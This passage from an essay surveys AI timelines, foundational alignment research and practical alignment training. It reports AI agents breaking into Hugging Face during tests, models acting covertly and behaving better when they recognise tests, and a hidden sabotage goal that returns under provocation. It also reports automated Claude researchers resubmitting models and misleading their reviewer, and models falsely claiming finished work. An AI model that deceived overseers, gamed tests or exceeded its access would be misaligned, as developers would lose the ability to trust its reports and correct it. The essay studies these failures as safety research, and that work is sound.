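It also counts against abandoning slow projects. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book or a doctorate that takes five years to be useful keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks governments give too little weight to an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may give too little weight to a late one. A late arrival also calls for different plans, because by 2035 other companies may lead the industry and China may have caught up in chips.

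### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the leading case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades, and they don't base this timeline on any limit to what AI can learn to do.

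Their argument is about the steps between an invention and its effects. Engineers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank audience, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Some individuals now use these editors to make simple apps, and software tailored to every user might come much later.

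Each step takes time, however capable the model is. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose models that reason before answering on any given day, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

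They conclude that society will have many chances to correct mistakes, because AI does its good and harm when people deploy it. They also think it is futile to plan for what comes after the next few decades. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to invest heavily in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that governments that neglect resilience may later have to resort to harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI. They are also developing an early warning system to detect when AI agents cross important thresholds. In Ord's terms, they favour flexible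 resources and course-setting, which remain useful even if nobody can yet see what the danger will look like.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their case on six points, including how slowly AI will spread and whether people should put off preparing for distant risks. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, however, describes a debate in which Kapoor and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that AGI won't arrive overnight, and Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower forecast was plausible. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

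A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption limits only some dangers. If a hospital takes fifteen years to adopt AI, the effect on doctors' jobs is delayed, but a misaligned system that can already reach the internet is not stopped. The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face had no customers, so the harm came before any ordinary deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the speed of adoption won't settle the safety question. They argue that people can control AI systems with external limits that work whatever the system's goals, and they say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring would have caught the agents before they got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI hadn't used that monitoring on those tests. Even if external control requires no scientific breakthrough,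 it may still fail because people don't apply it.

The other weak point is the claim that AI could become superintelligent by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the AI would prevent this. Vinding cites a similar argument by the software engineer Ramez Naam, who notes that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones. This feedback loop made Intel large, but its growth slowed instead of exploding. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since Intel's engineers didn't think any faster each time the chips improved. If AI did the engineers' work too, the remaining limits would be things like factories and electricity, and nobody knows how soon those would slow progress.

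Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. Someone who finds them mostly convincing therefore still has reason to prepare for the possibility that they are wrong, particularly now that laboratories and investors are organising around self-improvement.

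### If little time is left

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, worries about waiting too long. He told Reed (2026) that the best time for governments to slow AI down was in the past and the next best time is now. He thinks the companies' plans to keep superintelligence aligned might work, but all their evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways.

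He illustrates the problem with a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. It answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, because its good behaviour had not carried over to the new task. The team could correct this, but they might not get another attempt after a similar surprise with a superintelligence.

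Irving wants more research and slower development, and the calculation above shows why the two go together. If the deadline is three years away, postponing it by one year adds about 1,060 researcher-years. Without the delay, the field would need nearly 300 extra researchers today, growing in number at the same rate, to do the same amount of work by the original deadline. It can't hire that many experienced people quickly at any salary. Delay is also the only way to make time for research steps that depend on one another, because extra staff can't shorten such a sequence much.

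But these numbers overstate the benefit of a delay if researchers need to see more advanced systems before they can make them safe. The nearsightedness Ord describes depends on how far away the dangerous system is, and halting development keeps it far away. Irving hopes to get around this with mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems of superhuman AI. A short pause would also let companies switch to safer methods that run two to ten times more slowly, which none of them can easily do while racing the others.

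Slowing down would also delay benefits. Irving accepts that stronger models would do more for the economy, but he expects it to keep benefiting from existing ones for years, because people have barely learned to use them. Bostrom, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that the old and the very ill may die before a delayed superintelligence could help them.

How to divide effort between research and delay depends on how close the field is to a solution. If a few thousand more researcher-years would be enough, more research might solve alignment without any delay. If it needs tens of thousands, a one-year pause changes little, and only a much longer one would give the research time to succeed. Irving points out that even failed research could support the case for delay, because proof that a company's method can't work on superhuman systems would be a strong reason to stop building them.

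## Can foundational research deliver in time?

Irving's plan to imitate superhuman AI with mathematics and small experiments is a kind of foundational research. Foundational researchers want a principled reason to expect an AI system to behave well in untested situations. The institute best known for this work has turned to public campaigning because its leaders no longer expect results in time. Irving and his colleagues are making a new attempt with $160 million.

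### Why tests aren't enough

Suppose a company tests a model in 10,000 situations and sees no bad behaviour. It can be fairly sure the model misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of the kind it tested. The company has learned much less about other kinds, such as a project that runs for months without supervision. To trust the model in those situations, it needs a reason to think the good behaviour will carry over.

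Resolution, the non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, thinks the AI companies' methods don't provide such a reason. The methods work for now, but the companies can't tell whether or when that will change. Resolution hopes to do better in two ways. Researchers might come to understand deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's AI, well enough to rule out some outcomes just by knowing the training data and method. Or they might prove that a particular way of training leads to safe behaviour. Ideally they would have a full proof before anyone built a superintelligence, but Resolution expects to settle for much less.

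Some researchers doubt that alignment requires a proof. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. Another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can learn from repeated failures. This is a good reason to expect steady improvement while people can still correct the failures. But a later system might be able to prevent people from correcting it. Experience with earlier systems would then help only if it carried over, and foundational researchers want grounds for believing that it would.

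### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents and their goals. In a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, researchers compare this kind of work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903. The equation describes how a rocket moves in ideal conditions and was a useful step towards understanding real rockets. The researchers planned to improve simple models of an agent that lets its programmers correct mistakes in its goals.

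Many of the problems arise because a real agent has limited computing power. For a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, an agent might reasonably give each value from 0 to 9 a 10% chance, although the digit is mathematically fixed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. A theory of logical uncertainty would give the agent rules for such guesses. Researchers also want to know how an agent could trust the reasoning of a system similar to itself, for example when it designs its successor.

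Other problems arise because the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In the usual models, a fixed border separates an agent from its surroundings, but an AI system that can copy itself or rewrite its own code has no such border. Scott Garrabrant, in his work on "Cartesian frames", treats the border as dependent on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have worked on how an agent can reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider.

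The main gap in foundational research is between the agents it studies and neural networks. A theorem usually starts from an agent's beliefs and goals, but engineers don't write these into a language model. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read a goal from them reliably. A correct theorem can therefore be no help with a real model, because nobody can check whether the model meets the theorem's conditions.

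### Debate

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which one has won. Supporters of debate hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

Suppose an honest system and a dishonest one disagree about the sum of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The judge asks the dishonest system for separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. These must add up to its false total, so at least one of them is false. The honest system points to a false one, and the judge asks the dishonest system to split that half again. After about twenty rounds, the dishonest system is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge can look up.

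Resolution aims to add an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that training by debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to try. It aims to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

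The amount of data needed may be impractically large. If the error rate fell with the square root of the amount of data, lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million would take 100 million times as much data. Even if theorists showed that honesty wins when both systems play perfectly, real training could settle on a different strategy, and Resolution accepts that debate would be useless in that case. Most questions also don't split into parts as neatly as a sum does, so an honest system may detect that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

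### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Several solutions may fit the training data about equally well, and the theory describes which of them a learner will favour. In Watanabe's idealised case, it is roughly the solution with the lowest value of

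> *n* × *L* + λ × ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average error on each. λ measures how complex the solution is and is low when many nearby settings work just as well.

Suppose a simple solution has an average error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50 (invented figures). The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples, then favours the complex one. Its behaviour can therefore change quite suddenly, even though the new examples are no different from the old ones. Engineers who could estimate λ during training might be able to predict such a change.

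Suppose one solution makes a model honest and another makes it honest only when somebody is watching. If somebody was always watching during training, both solutions have the same error, and the learner favours the one with the lower λ. If that is the deceptive one, more training on the same kind of examples makes the problem worse, because ln *n* keeps growing. A good theory might predict this sort of failure, which ordinary tests might miss.

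However, Watanabe's idealised learner weighs all possible parameter values at once, while engineers adjust a single network step by step. The theory also can't specify what a model ought to do. Resolution says the theory may provide the "knobs", such as the best moment to intervene in training, but not the right settings for them. The hope is that debate or another form of scalable oversight can supply those settings.

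### Karnofsky's critique of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on agent foundations for longer than any other organisation discussed here. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first it aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

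Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, recommended against funding it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagines that the institute has designed a superintelligence and has a formal argument that the system's goals are safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked the argument. He would still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched the system on.

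The proof could contain a mistake, or its definition of "safe" could be wrong. The programmers might have chosen values with terrible consequences they hadn't foreseen, or the system might have a false picture of the world. Karnofsky quotes Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of proving their systems secure. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and here the first test would be irreversible.

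Karnofsky gives no calculation for the 90%, and says he has no tight argument for it. But he has a strong case against relying on a proof alone. The case against using theory together with experiments is much weaker, and Resolution accepts that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, one that only gives advice, as Google Maps shows the best route but doesn't drive the car. A superintelligence of this kind could help so much with safety research that earlier theoretical work would no longer matter. AI companies began with language models that only answered questions, but then turned them into agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face. Part of Karnofsky's idea is still relevant, though, because Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research.

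### Open Philanthropy's review

The institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and made agent foundations its main work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to find out how good that work was. MIRI chose five recent results, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, reviewed the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers, and an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

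The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one thought few computer scientists could have done the work in a paper on computer-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036, which now looks quite possible.

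Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it doubted its own assessment of MIRI's research. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

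MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' disappointment is weak evidence about the research, and donors have no good way to tell a productive theory group from an unproductive one.

The disagreement was partly about deep learning. MIRI doubted that anyone could align advanced AI without methods more principled than existing machine learning, and in 2017 it set out to find some.

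### MIRI gives up on its main projects

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the institute's search for new foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on the kind of training used in deep learning, and for ways of building systems whose reasoning people could easily follow. The institute spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. By then, Nate Soares, its executive director, thought the project had "largely failed", and he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

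Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was flawed. He and Yudkowsky also thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before advanced AI. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the project. Agent foundations research, including work by Garrabrant, Kosoy and Appel, continued alongside it.

MIRI made a larger change in 2023, which Malo Bourgon (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress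 towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save the world, but he expected every other plan to do even worse.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly gives the same reasons, but expresses less hope that a technical solution will arrive in time and somewhat more hope in governments. MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI praised its research, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

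At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, including theory that could help regulators. Work similar to MIRI's continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel to work on a mathematical approach to AI safety.

### What other groups can learn from MIRI

Much of this record concerns one small group, MIRI. It had a budget of about $2 million a year when Open Philanthropy reviewed it, and it later kept most of its research private, so outsiders had little chance to find its mistakes. The project it gave up in 2020 was meant to replace deep learning. Debate and singular learning theory could still work, because their supporters are trying to make deep learning safer instead.

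But MIRI's difficulties with time and judging progress affect everyone in the field. Its leaders gave up partly because of a deadline that every other group faces. And if a proof can't be trusted until somebody has tested it, a better team will also have difficulty judging its progress. Resolution acknowledges that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory has yet changed how the leading companies do deep learning. That is more worrying for the approach than MIRI's failure, because it covers several groups with different ideas.

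### Resolution's new bet

Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together researchers from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Irving had earlier worked on debate. Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to do this work. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

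Resolution received its grant from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. It can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A small part of the money is for research at other organisations. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at first, but Resolution hopes to raise more from others once it has results.

Its founders describe their projects as bets "all of which could fail", and say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. So they want to pursue several at once, including debate, learning theory, agent foundations and ways of estimating how often a model will do something very rare.

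Suppose Resolution pursues five projects, each with a 5% chance of success (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, at least one project succeeds about 23% of the time. But the projects may all depend on there being enough time left. If there is a 10% chance of that, and each project would then have an independent 50% chance, each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%.

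On the other hand, Resolution hopes that partial successes will add up. For example, a theory of learning could fill one of the main gaps in debate by showing which strategies real training will reach. The founders think this is more likely if the researchers share a building than if separate groups exchange ideas every six months.

They also expect AI systems to speed up the work. Current models can run experiments and prove some new theorems, but they are worse than the best people at deciding which theorems are worth proving. Resolution hopes that theory will help its staff reject bad results from automated research, but it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

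The new organisation could make the shortage of senior researchers worse, because it wants to hire the same people as everyone else. It doesn't currently plan to take on beginners who need a lot of supervision, and admits that this may reduce their opportunities. It will publish any evidence it finds that alignment is hard, which is one reason its founders didn't join an AI company.

### Is the problem too vague to solve?

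Before asking how long alignment would take to solve, a donor might ask whether it can be solved at all. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that it cannot be solved precisely, even in principle.

He begins with the fact that people want incompatible things. Some philosophers think the ideal number of future people is zero, while others want it to be as large as possible. People disagree just as deeply about whether any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. No single goal for a machine can satisfy all of them.

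Aligning a machine with just one person would still be difficult, because a brain can't hold enough information to settle every choice the future will bring. Nobody can work out what someone will want for dinner in twenty years if the ingredients don't exist yet. A little new information can also reverse a person's moral views. Vinding changed his own basic theory of ethics after reading arguments he hadn't considered. He concludes that no person has a complete set of preferences for a machine to copy.

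Vincent Conitzer makes the related point that human concepts may be as inadequate for guiding a superintelligence as ants' concepts would be for guiding humans. In his story, humans serve ants by helping with things that ants understand, such as building bridges and defending the colony, and so never get to investigate the world scientifically.

These arguments are convincing against the hope of building a machine that does exactly what humanity wants forever. But preventing a takeover requires much less. People who disagree about whether the future should be empty or crowded can still agree that an AI system shouldn't hack a company or stop people from switching it off. Vinding himself accepts that people can agree on rough safety rules and try to build them into machines.

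The objection still matters for proofs. A guarantee that unsafe behaviour will be rare is of little use if the theorists have defined "unsafe" badly, which was one of the dangers Karnofsky listed. Debate partly avoids this by letting a person judge each case, but then the guarantee is only as good as the judge, who may not understand the choices a superintelligence faces. The problem is probably insoluble if the definition has to be perfect. There is reason to think it can be solved with a rough definition, though nobody has shown that it can.

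### The odds when nobody knows the difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. In his model, a problem takes a fixed amount of work, *D*, to solve, and any less work yields nothing. Because *D* is so uncertain, he gives it a log-uniform distribution, which means that each doubling of the total effort is equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

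If people have already put in *z* units of work without success, and *D* is at most *y*, the chance of success before the total reaches *z*′ is

> ln(*z*′/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

Suppose alignment takes at most 10 million researcher-years, the first 5,000 have failed, and each further doubling of the total is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. About eleven doublings separate 5,000 from 10 million. Another 5,000 researcher-years would be the first of these, so its chance of success is about 9% (ln 2 / ln 2,000).

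The upper limit is a guess, but raising it from 10 million to a billion researcher-years lowers the chance only from 9% to 6%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar argument for problems in general. Under these assumptions, doubling the effort rarely solves a much larger or smaller share of one problem than of another.

It matters much more whether a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt multiplies the result by the probability that the problem is soluble, so a 9% chance becomes 4.5% if that probability is now one half. But someone who gave even odds before any work began should be less hopeful after 5,000 failed researcher-years, because failure was certain if the problem is insoluble and only about 47% likely if it is soluble. (This assumes that the range of possible difficulties starts at one researcher-year.)

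| Probability of a solution, before any work | The same, after 5,000 failed researcher-years | Chance that the next 5,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The deadline limits how much work people can do. Even if the whole technical safety workforce turned to this problem and kept growing at its usual rate, the chance of success using the third row of the table would be 1.5% with three years left, 8% with twelve and 14% with twenty. If superintelligence is three years away, a donor shouldn't count on foundational research, but a 1.5% chance isn't negligible for a problem this serious.

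Only 13 people in the September 2025 count were at theoretical organisations, so the total so far may be closer to 500 researcher-years than 5,000. If so, the next doubling has a 7% chance of success if the problem is soluble, slightly less than before, but takes only a tenth as much work. Sixty people at Resolution would need a little over eight years to do it. In three years they would add 180 researcher-years and have about a 3% chance of success if the problem is soluble, or 1.2% for someone who began with even odds that it is.

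That may be enough to justify the grant. Suppose there is a 5% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and a solution would remove all of that risk. To save as many lives in expectation as GiveWell's charities would with the same $160 million, Resolution would need about a 1 in 12,800 chance of success. A 1.2% chance is about 150 times that. Even if only one solution in ten came in time, and companies used only one in ten of those, the grant would still save slightly more lives in expectation than GiveWell's charities.

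The model makes the optimistic assumption that a solution could come at any moment. Cotton-Barratt adds a correction factor for cases where people can see that they are nowhere near success, such as sending people to other stars. MIRI's leaders took roughly this view of alignment. Someone who agrees with them might lower the 1.2% by a factor of a thousand. For a donor who counts only people now alive, malaria nets would then be a better use of the $160 million.

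An incomplete solution also has no value in the model, although a theory that predicted just one kind of failure could help companies well before anyone had a full proof.

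## Does practical alignment research reduce the danger?

Very few safety researchers work on theory. Most take an existing model, look for bad behaviour, try to train it away and test whether that worked. In one study, this approach cut deceptive behaviour in tests by a factor of about thirty. It is much harder to find out whether a model also behaves better outside the tests. Critics argue that some of the research has mainly made AI easier to sell.

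### From finding a bad behaviour to training it away

Suppose a model tells most people that spiders aren't insects, but agrees that they are whenever a user insists. Researchers call this sycophancy. To fix it, they collect questions in which a user states a false belief, and measure how often the model gives in. They might then train the model on truthful answers it has written, or use pairs of answers to train it to make the better one more likely.

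They can report the result as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

> share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that resisted 60% of the false beliefs before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap.

The model may have learned only how to handle that set of questions, so researchers also test it on questions they kept out of the process. They can have another AI system hold long conversations with the model to provoke the old behaviour. They also check that the model can still do mathematics and follow instructions, because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless.

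### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of behaviour that matters more for a takeover. They looked for covert actions, such as lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to think through written rules against such actions before doing anything. The training also included ordinary requests, so that the models wouldn't become overcautious.

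The tests covered 26 set-ups and more than 180 environments, many of them very different from the training. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* gives these rates of covert action:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Some of the remaining cases were troubling. Models sometimes quoted the rules correctly and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify a deception.

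The larger problem is that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. One model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning, and less often when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better because they recognise a test.

In the worst case, the model's ability to recognise tests could explain the entire drop in covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%. Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 97% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. The study doesn't show that o3 behaved this way, but the results can't rule it out.

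*OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models*, a brief summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports only about a twofold reduction in situations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. If that is right, the training is still worth doing, but a company that expected a thirtyfold improvement would badly misjudge its product.

Two further experiments tested how long the effect lasts. The researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future system and then trained it to behave well. The sabotage disappeared, but came back when they used prompts designed to provoke it. They also took a model that had received the safety training and trained it further on performance alone, and its covert actions increased again. AI companies keep training their models for performance, so they may have to repeat the safety training and the tests each time.

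Researchers could learn this much because they could read the models' reasoning, as Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* points out. Some of that reasoning was still hard to follow. The models often called their overseers "watchers" and used "illusions" in ways that kept changing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, told Wiblin that time for this research is running out, because models can now scheme well enough to be studied but can't yet hide it completely.

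### Does training reward good behaviour, or not getting caught?

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that nobody should be surprised when models behave better in tests. They imagine an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and mustn't reveal what is in its owner's private messages. One version of the agent never reveals anything. Another reveals a secret whenever that helps and nobody will notice. Training affects the two as follows:

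| Situation | Agent that never tells | Agent that tells when it is safe | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would notice | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Treats both the same |
| The developer scores the result but misses the leak | Keeps the secret and loses the deal | Leaks the secret and wins the deal | Favours the second agent |
| The developer doesn't score the result | Keeps the secret | Leaks it when that pays | None |

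Training never favours the honest agent over the dishonest one, but it can favour the dishonest agent, and this effect is stronger when training gives more reward for finished tasks. Baum and colleagues add that a penalty may not deter a model if the gain is large enough, even when the model predicts that it will be caught.

This argument doesn't establish that trained models are dishonest, and Baum and colleagues don't claim it does. Never leaking may be simpler to learn than leaking only when unobserved. Their more serious point is that tests can't settle whether a model is honest, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be alone may have recognised the test. Developers can also look for evidence in old records of real work, where a model had less reason to suspect a test, but they will find only the violations they can recognise.

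Baum and colleagues recommend making it impossible for an agent to break rules it must never break, for example by denying it access to a message it must not leak. They also recommend rewarding agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI began doing this more after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Finding and testing a fix takes researchers a lot of time, so AI companies want to automate the work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help alignment research keep up with AI development. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a project that automated the correction of sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

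The most thorough experiment so far came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, hiding uncertainty, and obeying instructions planted in a document. Five copies worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour. It then posted its score for the other copies to see and build on. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or imitated a stronger model.

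According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods did little harm to general ability, though the check ruled out only statistically clear losses and covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

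Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each and together produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving Claude a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

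Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. With a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 150 tries is about 78%. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the score and passed the ability check, so Claude only had to find one that did both.

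Anthropic's figures for deception also show a much smaller advantage for Claude when the best methods are compared instead of the averages. Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The cost may matter more than who won. Five copies of Claude together cost about $20 an hour, so a 48-hour search cost about $960, not counting the computers used for training. One human researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single untested idea.

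In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison makes the automated method look better than it is, because the score covers only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training.

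Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

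### Errors that reviewers cannot catch

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that tests can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about the rest of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to make the next one safe. Before releasing the next system, the developers need to estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can measure this chance directly, so someone has to judge it from many separate experiments. Human judgement on such questions can be wrong in consistent ways, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that a safety assessment could be convincing but badly mistaken even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

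Human researchers make mistakes too, but training can make an AI system's mistakes harder to find. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the research is better than before, but the same reviewers would see nothing wrong with the 10 errors that remain.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce more papers than people can read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

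Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming and reads ten reassuring papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, in which case they would have looked reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

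In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible aether, and their mistake did little harm, but the developers of a superintelligence may not get the chance to correct a serious one.

Bowkis and colleagues predict that automated research will be worse than human research, but they haven't measured how often reviewers miss errors in it. They don't consider the problem hopeless. They suggest testing review methods on questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't. They also suggest asking one AI system to hide errors in a set of papers while people and other systems look for them.

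### What human researchers should work on now

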